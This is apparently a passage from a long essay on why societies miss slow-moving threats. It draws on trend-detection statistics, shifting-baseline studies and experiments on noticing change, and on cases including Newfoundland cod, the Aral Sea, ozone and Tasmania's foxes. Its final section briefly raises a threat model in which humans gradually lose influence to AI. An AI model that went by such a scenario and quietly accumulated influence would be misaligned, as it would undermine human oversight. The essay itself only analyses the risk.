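Bardi's and Tainter's theories both predict that Rome would run short of silver, so debased coins cannot show which is right. It would help to know how much labour Roman miners needed for each kilogram of silver, decade by decade, and how many soldiers and officials the state employed. Bardi's theory would be more plausible if mining became much harder before the army and bureaucracy expanded under Diocletian, and Tainter's if the mines stayed productive while each extra soldier or official brought less security.

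Bardi and colleagues point out that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Rome's Spanish mines. They cite evidence that the mines got deeper and that mining collapsed during the crisis of the third century. They accept that this does not prove depletion stopped the mining, since wars and plague could also have done so.

Farmland may be a better test than silver, because most Romans lived by farming. Depletion can hardly explain the abandoned fields in Egypt, where the Nile renewed the soil.

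The theories also differ on what happens after a government cuts its costs. Tainter expects people to get more in return for their effort. In Bardi's model, cutting the bureaucracy does not bring back the earlier prosperity, because the resource is still depleted. Byzantium's recovery after it cut military pay fits Tainter better. But the recovery was slow and the empire had fewer people to feed, so some of its soils and forests may have had time to recover too.

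## Experiments and surveys on noticing slow change

In a mathematical model, the modeller decides what people notice. Psychologists and ecologists can test what real people notice, but to judge the results fairly, they need to know how hard a slow change is to detect.

### How long a trend stays hidden

Suppose a place warms by 0.017 °C a year, or 1.7 °C in a century. As with Diamond's hidden warming, an observer can be fairly sure of the trend once the fitted slope is twice its standard error, which is the typical gap between the fitted slope and the true one. That error is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, σ, divided by the square root of a sum: the squared distance of each year from the middle year, added up over all *n* years. For a long run of years the sum is close to *n*³/12, so

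standard error ≈ σ√(12/*n*³)

For a trend of *b* degrees a year, this gives the earlier formula for the wait, (48σ²/*b*²)^(1/3). The table shows the wait for the warming of 0.017 °C a year, and the slowest trend that would pass the same test in eight years of readings.

| Yearly noise (σ) | Years needed to detect 0.017 °C a year | Slowest trend detectable in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 55 | 0.31 °C a year |
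| 0.5 °C | 35 | 0.15 °C a year |
| 0.2 °C | 19 | 0.06 °C a year |
| 0.1 °C | 12 | 0.03 °C a year |

These estimates are optimistic. After 55 years the slope is twice its standard error only on average, so an observer still has about an even chance of missing the trend. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 69 years. The formula also assumes that each year's noise is independent of the last. If warm years tend to follow warm years, the wait is longer.

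Long records help because doubling the length of a record cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds. Averaging readings from many weather stations helps less than it might, because the stations share much of their weather. If their shared noise is 0.5 °C, detecting the change takes at least 35 years, however many stations are averaged.

A person relying on eight years of memory could not detect this trend at any noise level in the table. How far back people actually compare is a question for psychologists.

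### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation takes the conditions it first met as normal and so overlooks earlier losses. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. Unlike Diamond's creeping normality, it does not require anyone to forget the past, because even perfect memories are lost when old people die. If fish stocks fall by 20 per cent in each of five working lives, every generation sees a 20 per cent loss, but the total loss is 67 per cent.

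Researchers looked for this pattern by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the young ones did.

A difference of this kind is almost bound to appear, since someone who has fished for fifty years has had time to watch more species disappear. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* used interviews to reconstruct changes since 1970, which gives everyone the same starting date. Older fishers again tended to report larger declines. But a fisher born in 1980 can only guess what 1970 was like, and an older one may exaggerate the catches of his youth. Interviews alone cannot show how much each of these problems contributes to the difference.

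Papworth, Rist and colleagues wrote in 2009 that better evidence would require independent data showing that the environment changed, and reports from people that are consistent with those data. They also distinguished two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, young people do not know what the world was like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change believe that things were always as they are now. Their study, described in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, compared villagers' memories of birds with records of the birds.

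The two kinds of forgetting have different remedies. If young people suffer only from generational amnesia, they can learn about past conditions from their elders or from a book. Elders with personal amnesia cannot help them, because they have forgotten those conditions themselves.

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* reports a large online survey about ten British bird species. The survey mainly found generational amnesia. A few people also showed personal amnesia, meaning they had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change. According to Anthropocene's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the researchers then asked about the three most threatened species, the house sparrow, the cuckoo and the tree pipit. For the sparrow and the pipit, older people judged the decline more accurately and were more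 likely to support conservation. The researchers conclude that generational amnesia reduces support for conservation. It may, but older people could also care more about birds for other reasons, such as having more time to watch them.

*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* found a different result among nature reserve managers. Experienced and less experienced managers did not differ significantly in how many birds they thought there were now, how many there could be, or how many they were aiming for. The sample could have been too small to reveal a difference, but the researchers calculated that any effect would be too small to matter in practice. This is encouraging evidence that professionals can resist the syndrome, but it would also fit if all the managers were working from the same baseline and that baseline was too low.

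### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Surveys ask people to recall the past, and their answers may be inaccurate or insincere. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues instead studied what people mentioned unprompted. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those containing weather words for each county and week.

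People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and time of year. The team wanted to know how long such weather stayed worth mentioning, but it had less than three years of tweets, too short a period to follow people as they got used to a new climate. It instead compared counties and seasons that had warmed or cooled by different amounts since 1981–1990. In cold weather, a week 3 °C colder than the average for that period drew extra comment, but this effect disappeared where such cold had recurred for more than five years. Comment on heat seemed to fade even faster, though that result is less certain and holds only for hot and humid weeks. When the team included drier places, the effect of heat shrank and the margins of error became large.

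The pattern suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. If so, steady warming looks no larger after fifty years than after ten, as with Diamond's friends and the Montana snow. Moore and colleagues applied this moving baseline to 40 climate projections for the rest of this century, assuming high emissions. The United States gets much hotter relative to a fixed baseline, but about a quarter of the years feel cooler than normal relative to the moving one.

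People might stop mentioning the heat because they have adapted to it, perhaps by buying air conditioners. To test this, the team measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made people's language more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, so people apparently still suffered from the weather after they had stopped talking about it.

Tweet counts are a limited measure of what people notice, because someone who has known for years that summers are getting hotter may see no reason to say so again. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study does not show that the loss of interest changed anyone's beliefs about the climate, which also depend on politics and on what people think scientists agree about. Someone can accept from a graph that the planet is warming and still find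 this July's heat ordinary.

### The frog that jumps

Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the false story that a frog jumps out of hot water but lets itself boil if the water warms slowly enough. The physicist Christopher Baird explains in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* (2012) that a frog tries to escape once the water is uncomfortably hot, however slowly it warmed, while a frog dropped into boiling water dies before it can jump. Baird relies partly on the business magazine Fast Company, which interviewed scientists and tried the experiment.

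The real frog reacts to the heat itself, so it does not need to remember how warm the water was ten minutes ago. It is therefore a poor model for missing a trend but a fair one for reacting late, since a threat can do harm long before it causes pain. The tweets also suggest that people, like the frog, keep feeling the discomfort, though people have no obvious way to escape it.

### Graphs and frozen lakes

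If people remember only the last few years, a graph might make up for it. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested which kind of graph does this best in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They told 799 participants about Townsville, an invented town with cold winters where people skate on the lake. Some participants saw a graph of average winter temperatures over about 80 years, and the rest saw a record of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that both versions showed an equally strong trend.

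People who saw the temperature graph rated the impact of climate change at 6.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, while people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. A similar experiment with records from five real lakes gave averages of 6.7 and 7.8, respectively. The difference remained when the temperature graph included a trend line, so the temperature group had not simply failed to see the trend.

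In another experiment, the team asked 398 people whether the record they saw contained a sudden change. The researchers had built in a constant rate of change, so no record did, but 73 per cent of those who saw the lake record thought they saw one, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. People who perceived a sudden change also rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues found that an ideal statistical reasoner would be prone to the same illusion. A slow drift in temperature can look like ordinary variation, but several frozen winters followed by several ice-free ones look like a switch from one state to another.

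The lake example may also have worked better because losing a skating season is sadder than a change in a number. The team tested this by relabelling the winters as above or below 29 °F. The emotional labels made some difference when the trend was unclear and little when it was obvious.

The ratings in this experiment count against the idea that people overlook gradual change. A simple record was enough to make volunteers notice a trend that would have taken most of a lifetime to experience. People who looked at plain temperatures for a minute or two rated the impact above 6 out of 10, and in a further experiment, people who saw either kind of graph were more concerned than people who saw no data. The lake graph produced ratings about one point higher than the temperature graph did, but nobody measured whether it led anyone to act.

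Liu and colleagues also cite a survey in which many Floridians could not detect temperature increases over five years. They treat this as an example of people missing gradual change, but probably hardly anyone could have detected a trend over so short a period. If random variation between years had a standard deviation of 1 °C, a trend would have to be at least about 0.6 °C a year, or twice its standard error, to be detectable from five yearly readings.

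### Reacting too little and too much

A person who sees an unusual reading has to decide whether it reflects a real change or just chance. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, turned this decision into a game with coloured balls. The computer starts by drawing from a red urn, which holds mostly red balls. Before each draw, it has a fixed chance of switching permanently to a blue urn, which holds mostly blue balls. After each draw, players state the probability that the switch has happened.

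The right answer depends on two things besides the balls. One is *q*, the chance of a switch before each draw. The other is *d*, which measures how clearly a ball points to its urn: the share of blue balls in the blue urn divided by their share in the red one. If a player thinks the probability of a switch so far is *p*, then after a blue ball the odds should become

*d* × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*] / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

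Suppose the first ball is blue. If *q* is 2 per cent and *d* is 1.5, the probability of a switch is only about 3 per cent. If *q* is 20 per cent and *d* is 9, it is about 69 per cent, so the same ball should cause far more alarm.

Forty people at the University of Chicago, most of whom had taken several courses in mathematics or statistics, each played 18 rounds of ten balls. Massey and Wu kept *q* and the contents of the urns on the screen and paid players for accuracy. Players reacted too weakly in 11 of the 12 versions of the game. In the clearest and least stable games, a blue ball should typically have raised a player's estimate by 23 percentage points, but the estimate rose by only 12. In the noisiest and most stable games, the estimate should have risen by about 6 points but rose by 2.

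Massey and Wu use the term "system neglect" for people's tendency to focus on the latest signal and pay too little attention to the process that produced it. People therefore underreact most when change is likely and the signals are clear, and are more inclined to overreact when change is rare and the signals are noisy. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) report that research on such judgments has supported this pattern.

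In the urn experiments the switch happens all at once, so they do not test slow change directly. If the pattern carries over to slow change, it complicates Diamond's explanation. A slow threat hidden in large fluctuations resembles the noisy, stable games, in which people tend to overreact. The typical mistake might then be to raise the alarm after every bad harvest, and after several false alarms, neighbours could reasonably ignore the next one.

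### Misconduct in small steps

Slow change can also affect standards of behaviour. For years the best-known experiments on this were those in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In the first, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the amount. For half of them, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, both groups saw identical estimates. The gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent.

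The result is no longer safe to use, because a direct replication of one of the jar paper's studies did not confirm the original result. Max Bazerman took part in the replication and no longer stands by the paper's claims, according to his February 2025 statement in Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page where researchers account for work they published with Francesca Gino. He also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in The Atlantic, reports that a Harvard investigation concluded Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, which she denies. The jar paper was not one of those four.

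Even before the replication, the first experiment had a weakness, because it could not distinguish approvers who failed to notice the exaggeration from those who noticed and took the money. An approver earned 4 per cent of each approved estimate, or 56 cents for a $14 estimate, and faced a 10 per cent risk of a $5 fine for approving an inflated one, an average cost of 50 cents. Someone who noticed the exaggeration could therefore still expect to make a few cents by approving it. Gino and Bazerman designed their later studies partly to rule this out.

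Experiments on people's own dishonesty have produced conflicting results. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in the Journal of Applied Psychology in which people whose chances to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of other groups. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) found the opposite in four experiments on bribery. Severe corruption was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly than when people had first engaged in minor forms of it. Both results may be right, since the tasks were different, but they concern what people will do themselves, not what they notice in others. There is currently no good experimental basis for the claim that watchdogs miss misconduct because it grows slowly.

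### From volunteers to institutions

Most of these studies test one person at a time, without colleagues, archives or responsibility for anything. A government has all three, and the statistics suggest that archives matter most. A clerk at Lagash who might have needed 84 years to detect the fall in yields would have needed only about 18 if he could average a hundred fields whose harvests varied independently. But a poor flood would have hurt many fields at once, so the true figure is probably between the two. A Pueblo farmer had no written records and had to rely on memory and on what older people told him. One of the researchers behind the village bird study warned that time can warp collective memories as well as individual ones, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring, Imperial College London reported.

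People who keep an archive still have to choose a baseline, however. Moore and colleagues note that even scientists use reference periods ranging from preindustrial times to the last 30 years. An office that always compared each year with the previous 30 would still suffer from creeping normality, even with the full record in its files.

Pauly's original complaint was about experts of this kind, fisheries scientists who compared fish stocks with those at the start of their own careers and had no accepted way to use older reports. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. An anecdote like that does not fit into a table of annual catches, so scientists leave it out even if somebody has written it down. The study of reserve managers suggests that this is not inevitable, but nobody has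 tested enough kinds of institution to say how common it is.

Consulting a group is a less reliable remedy than keeping records. A group can cancel out errors that differ from person to person, but system neglect is an error that people tend to share. In Massey and Wu's main results, the median player still underreacted in nearly every version of the game.

Practice might help more, depending on what people practise on. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) tested learning in 12 environments. On average people improved with experience, but they improved significantly in some environments and hardly at all in others, and much depended on whether the feedback was consistent. Slow threats give poor feedback. Massey and Wu's players found out after every ten balls whether and when the urn had switched, 18 times in one sitting. An official who watches salt build up in the soil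 gets one harvest a year, and may retire before anyone can tell him whether the first run of bad harvests was the start of a trend.

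## Modern cases with documented warnings

Modern governments leave reports, survey results and minutes, so historians can often find out when officials learned of a slow threat and what they did next. Such records exist for Newfoundland's cod, the Aral Sea, the ozone layer and a suspected invasion of foxes in Tasmania that probably never happened.

### Newfoundland cod

Northern cod, which live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign trawlers took most of the fish. Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and expected the stock to rebuild.

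Government scientists estimated the size of the stock partly from their own survey trawls and partly from the amount that commercial trawlers caught per hour. Roughly,

catch rate = *qN*

where *N* is the number of fish and *q* is the share of them that a boat catches in an hour. Better sonar, engines and nets raise *q*. So does crowding, because a trawler that finds a dense shoal can fill its net even if there are few cod anywhere else. Suppose the stock shrinks by 7 per cent a year while *q* grows by 8 per cent. After ten years more than half the fish have gone, but the catch rate is 4 or 5 per cent higher than at the start.

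Inshore fishers set traps near the coast and waited for the cod to arrive each summer, so they could not follow the fish as trawlers did. Their catches fell during the 1980s, and they complained that trawlers were taking too much. Officials thought cold water might be keeping the cod offshore. In 1986, biologists Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green, working for an association of inshore fishers, argued that the official estimates of the cod stock were too high.

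By 1989 the government's scientists had reached much the same conclusion. They had underestimated how heavily boats were fishing the stock, and their new figures implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The government set it at 235,000 tonnes because a deeper cut would have eliminated too many jobs. Bad data can explain the high quotas of the mid-1980s, but not this one. The government finally stopped most cod fishing in July 1992, which put tens of thousands of people out of work.

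According to the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the weight of adult cod fell from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, recovered through the 1980s and then plunged in the early 1990s. The slow decline therefore came before the famous mistakes, and the officials who saw a recovery in the 1980s were partly right.

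The assessment also estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose sharply around 1992–94. At the peak rate, only about 8 per cent of cod aged five or more would have survived a year without any fishing, compared with at least 67 per cent in earlier years. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers, who studied the cod collapse soon afterwards, blamed overfishing instead. Lower quotas would have left more cod in the sea, but if the newer estimates are right, many of them would have died anyway.

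The commercial fishery reopened in 2024. At the start of 2026 there were about 542,000 tonnes of adult cod, and the assessment gives a 70 per cent chance that the stock is in the "Healthy Zone". Canada has raised the quota from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026 (SeafoodSource, *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*). The conservation group Oceans North (2026) objects that the latest increase may not be sustainable. If boats take about 64,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the new commercial quota, the assessment gives a 44 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026.

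The label "healthy" also obscures a change in the baseline. Scientists define the healthy zone by the stock size that would give the largest sustainable catch, and they have lowered their estimate of that size. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat acknowledges that the stock's status has therefore tended to improve by more than the amount of fish alone would justify. The revisions may be correct, since the ocean may now support fewer cod, but they still shift the baseline, even though the scientists have kept the old data.

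### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, a salt lake in Soviet Central Asia, was the fourth largest lake in the world. It got nearly all its water from two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, which the Soviet government diverted to grow cotton. By 1987 the lake had lost 40 per cent of its area and two-thirds of its water.

Past experience could easily have misled the planners. Farmers in the region expanded irrigation from about 3 million hectares in 1900 to 5 million in 1960 without measurably reducing the flow into the lake. The geographer Philip Micklin explains in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* that the canals mostly took water that would otherwise have evaporated or soaked away as the rivers crossed the desert and flooded their deltas. That supply ran out in the 1960s, and from then on each newly irrigated field took water that would have reached the lake.

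Planners had forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s that more irrigation would shrink the Aral Sea substantially. A number of experts thought this worthwhile, because a cubic metre of river water earned far more in a cotton field than in the lake. Some even favoured reducing the lake to a pool of brine.

Multinational Monitor (1990) instead reports that planners did not consider the effect on the lake, although several scientists had warned that it would shrink. Micklin's account is more detailed. Both accounts could be true if the ministry that ordered the diversions ignored other people's forecasts.

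The experts misjudged the side effects. They expected the first salts left on the dry lake bed to do little harm to plants, and the more poisonous ones to form a hard crust that the wind could not move. Nobody heeded the few scientists who disagreed. No such crust formed. By Micklin's figures, the wind carried about 43 million tonnes of salt a year onto the surrounding land, and the lake lost 20 of its 24 native fish species and a fishery that had supported some 60,000 jobs. The smaller lake also moderated the climate less. In the northern delta of the Amu Darya, the growing season shortened by about ten days, which forced some cotton plantations to switch to rice.

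The change was obvious without statistics. The lake's water level had varied by less than a metre between 1910 and 1960, but by 1971 it had dropped 2.4 metres. Planners still expanded cotton growing well into the 1980s, according to *Asia's Environments* (2021). The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the Soviet leadership did not resolve to cut irrigation projects and send more water to the lake until September 1988. Most of the lake has since dried up, although Kazakhstan has restored part of the northern basin with a dam.

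The planners therefore chose to let the Aral Sea shrink, and better monitoring would only have confirmed what they expected. A better forecast of the side effects might have changed their decision, but it is hard to be sure. The people who lost their fishery and breathed the dust had little influence over the officials who set the cotton targets, and those officials continued with their plans after the first salt storms.

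### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions:

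Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules (O₃).

When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Consumers could switch to pumps and other propellants at little cost. But industry kept finding other uses for CFCs, while scientists' forecasts of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Pressure for further limits weakened. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs.

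Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was now falling by about a third every spring. They could recognise the change because the station had measured ozone since 1957. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

Producers also changed their position. In 1986 DuPont, the largest of them, accepted the need for international limits, and it had good commercial reasons to. An environmental group had sued the US government to force it to regulate CFCs, and a national limit would have left foreign competitors free to keep selling them, whereas an international limit would restrict everyone. DuPont had also looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped because they cost more than CFCs. A limit would make CFCs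 scarce and give the substitutes a market. The growing evidence of harm may also have influenced DuPont, and historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

On 16 September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze production of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten more years to comply, and members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

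Halving production was not enough. Suppose a gas lasts 100 years in the air on average, and factories have released an amount *E* every year for twenty years. The air then contains

100*E*(1 − e^(−0.2)) ≈ 18*E*

and loses about 0.18*E* a year. To stop the total from rising, factories would have to cut their emissions by about 82 per cent. Governments tightened the protocol in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries stopped nearly all production of CFCs by 1996. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

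The ban on CFC spray cans shows that a government can act on a theory before anyone sees damage, at least when the action is cheap. The global limits came only after the discovery of the ozone hole, much as the Dutch built stronger barriers after a flood. In 2001, the European Environment Agency included CFCs and related gases in a collection of cases in which governments heeded warnings too late. Thirteen years passed between the hypothesis and the protocol, and much of the CFC released in that time is still in the air.

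### Foxes in Tasmania

Foxes have helped wipe out many small native mammals on the Australian mainland, but they never became established in Tasmania. In his 2003 lecture on Edge, Diamond said that someone had recently released 32 foxes there. Environmentalists begged the government to kill them before the breeding season began in July 2002, but the government "debated and delayed" and did not commit a million dollars until about June. Diamond offered this as an example of doing too little, too late, and said he had not heard how it ended.

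Reports at the time put the number of foxes at 11 to 19, but the police found no physical evidence that anyone had released any. *Opportunistically Acquired Evidence is Unsuitable Data to Model Fox (Vulpes vulpes) Distribution* (Marks, Obendorf and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 17 incidents between 1998 and 2009 that people had taken as signs of foxes. It found 14 unreliable or poorly documented, and only one highly credible, a fox that escaped from a ship in 1998. In more than ten years, nobody confirmed a live fox by trapping, shooting or filming it, despite more than 3,000 reported sightings.

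The programme's best evidence was DNA from animal droppings. Staff and volunteers collected 9,940, and 61 tested positive for fox. A test that wrongly identifies 0.6 per cent of droppings as fox would give about 60 positives from that many droppings, even on an island with no foxes. In *The dispersion and detection patterns of mtDNA-assigned red fox Vulpes vulpes scats*, the same team checked for this kind of error. A fox leaves about eight droppings a day, so a trained dog that finds one should often find another nearby. In Tasmania, dogs did so in only 2 of 36 cases. Even on assumptions that favoured the programme, the team put the probability of so few pairs at about 1 in 100,000.

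David Obendorf, a veterinary pathologist on the team, had been a public critic of the programme for years, so independent tests are valuable. Caley, Ramsey and Barry (2015), in *Inferring the Distribution and Demography of an Invasive Species from Sighting Data*, simulated many possible invasions and kept those that produced fox carcasses in the same years as the four in the official record. They concluded that by 2013 the foxes had most likely died out or survived only in small numbers. They assumed that the carcasses were real finds, although some or all may have been hoaxes.

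A second test avoids that assumption. Caley, Hosack and Barry (2017), in *Making inference from wildlife collision data*, counted animals that aircraft hit on runways. Between 2002 and 2014, aircraft elsewhere in Australia hit 42 foxes and 137 rabbits and hares. In Tasmania they hit 15 rabbits and hares but no foxes. If foxes had been widespread in Tasmania, the mainland figures suggest that aircraft there should have hit about 7.6 of them, and the probability of hitting none would have been about 0.001. The result rules out a large population but not a few stray foxes.

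The programme was slow to stop partly because its supporters had come to believe that foxes were widespread but too rare for most methods to find, a belief that further failed searches could hardly contradict. A Tasmanian parliamentary committee's *Inquiry into the Efficiency and Effectiveness of the Fox Eradication Program* (2009) told the government to assume that foxes were present, and not to let the programme be "unreasonably distracted by an on-going need to substantiate" their presence. The committee reasoned that nobody was likely to be spreading fox droppings around the island. This was sensible but did not address the possibility of laboratory error.

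The *2017 investigation reports* (2017) of Tasmania's Integrity Commission describe a complaint that programme staff had faked evidence to keep their funding. The Commission found no direct evidence that they had, but it did find that some employees doubted the evidence themselves and that the programme was reluctant to publicise hoaxes for fear of copycats. Managers had relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of proof should not delay a reasonable response to a risk of serious or irreversible harm.

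Estimates of the cost include A$30–50 million (Stock & Land, *The great fox fable*), A$50 million (The New Daily, *Tasmania’s multi-million-dollar fox hunt ‘likely based on hoax’*, 2016) and A$60 million (SBS, *Government outfoxed by faeces, says MP*). By comparison, PestSmart's *Fox eradication in Tasmania* cites an estimate that an established fox population would cost more than A$20 million a year and threaten over 70 native species. The state's own web page, NRE Tasmania's *European Red Foxes*, now lists the fox that arrived by ship in 1998 as the most recent arrival and does not mention the alleged releases of 2001.

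Diamond's example now shows almost the opposite of what he intended, because the early delay probably did no harm and the later persistence probably wasted money. He could not have known this in 2003, but the case shows how easily people who write about ignored warnings can assume the warnings were correct.

### How often are warnings wrong?

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, looks for other false alarms. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation of a health or environmental risk, and checked each against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then scientific journals.

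To count as a false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. Regulators must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third the evidence was still uncertain. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, or critics had looked at only one of several dangers. Just four cases passed both tests:

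| False alarm in the United States | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had farmers plant extra maize in case the disease returned |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Tried to vaccinate the whole population |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a cancer warning on the label |
| Food irradiation | Held back approval for about twenty years |

The swine flu programme did the most damage. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people had the injection before officials suspended the programme in December, because it seemed to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The epidemic never came, and the government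 later paid $83 million in compensation.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precautions. The first conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because four out of 88 is the share of complaints about overregulation that met a strict definition of a false alarm, not the share of warnings that were false. The uncertain cases may include more false alarms. Also, if regulators usually wait for strong evidence, they will make few needless rules, but that low number does not show how many they would make if they acted on weaker warnings.

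The European Environment Agency's collection of missed warnings has the opposite bias, because its editors chose only cases where harm followed. *Twelve late lessons* explains that contributors had to identify the first credible scientific warning in each case and what officials did about it. In its later chapter *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, the agency judged that a lack of political will seemed even more important in those cases than a lack of trusted information. That agrees with Diamond's impression that groups fail most often by not trying, but both he and the agency relied on cases they had picked themselves.

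### What a false alarm adds to Diamond's stages

| Case | Diamond's stage |
|---|---|
| Newfoundland cod | Failure to perceive until the late 1980s, then too little, too late |
| Aral Sea | Failure to try, because others bore the cost, after a failure to anticipate the side effects |
| Ozone layer | Success, after a delay |
| Tasmanian foxes | None: the government tried to solve a problem that probably did not exist |

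Diamond's stages begin with a real problem, so they have no place for a mistaken warning. In practice, officials do not know which kind of warning they have. Suppose a threat is real with probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that acting would prevent a fraction *e* of the expected loss at a cost *C*. Looking only at money, they should act if

*peL* > *C*

A fox population that cost A$20 million a year forever would represent a loss of about A$400 million today at an interest rate of 5 per cent. If a A$50 million programme had a one in two chance of eradicating the foxes, it would be worthwhile as long as the probability that they existed was above 25 per cent. Including the value of the native animals would lower that threshold. On this reasoning, the Tasmanian government may have been right to start the hunt but wrong to continue it for so long, because each year without a live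 fox should have lowered the estimated probability that there were any.

Marks and colleagues would require more, arguing that an eradication programme is justified only after rigorous evidence shows that the animal is present. If the species breeds quickly, that proof may come too late to remove it. A smaller first step can help. In 1976 one member of the US vaccine committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought the vaccine would take too long to distribute. Had the government followed the suggestion, it would still have paid for the vaccine, but the people who fell ill after vaccination would not have been vaccinated.

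A review published by PestSmart (2020) points out that people could blame Tasmania's fox hunters for failing to keep the island free of foxes if they killed any, and for wasting public money if they found none. An official who prevents a slow disaster also faces the complaint about wasted money, because the public sees the expense but not the harm it prevented.

A slow threat usually leaves more time to check a warning than a breeding fox population does. But that time depends on how quickly people could undo the damage as well as how quickly it grows. Canada could close its cod fishery within days of deciding to, but the stock took decades to recover. CFCs keep destroying ozone for decades after production ends.

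## Would people notice a gradual loss of influence to AI?

A gradual loss of human influence to AI might be easy to miss, because nobody has a measure of influence comparable to fisheries scientists' counts of cod. Diamond's first two stages, failing to anticipate a problem and failing to perceive it, suggest several ways this could happen. Kulveit and colleagues have already published a warning, so the loss would not surprise everyone, but officials, employers and voters might still fail to expect it or to recognise it when it came.

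### Is earlier automation a fair guide?

Diamond's first cause, lack of experience, applies fully to AI because nobody has lived in an economy that needs little human work, just as Montana's settlers had never lived among dry forests. People who lack experience tend to reason by analogy, and the obvious analogy here is earlier automation, in which machines and software replaced factory operators and clerks.

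Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, uses this analogy to forecast AI's effect on jobs. He expects AI to displace up to 9 per cent of workers if it eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In August 2025 he and a colleague had forecast 6 to 7 per cent on the same assumption. Briggs also found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, but fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes a similar comparison to the past forty years, with workers aged 35 and over worst affected.

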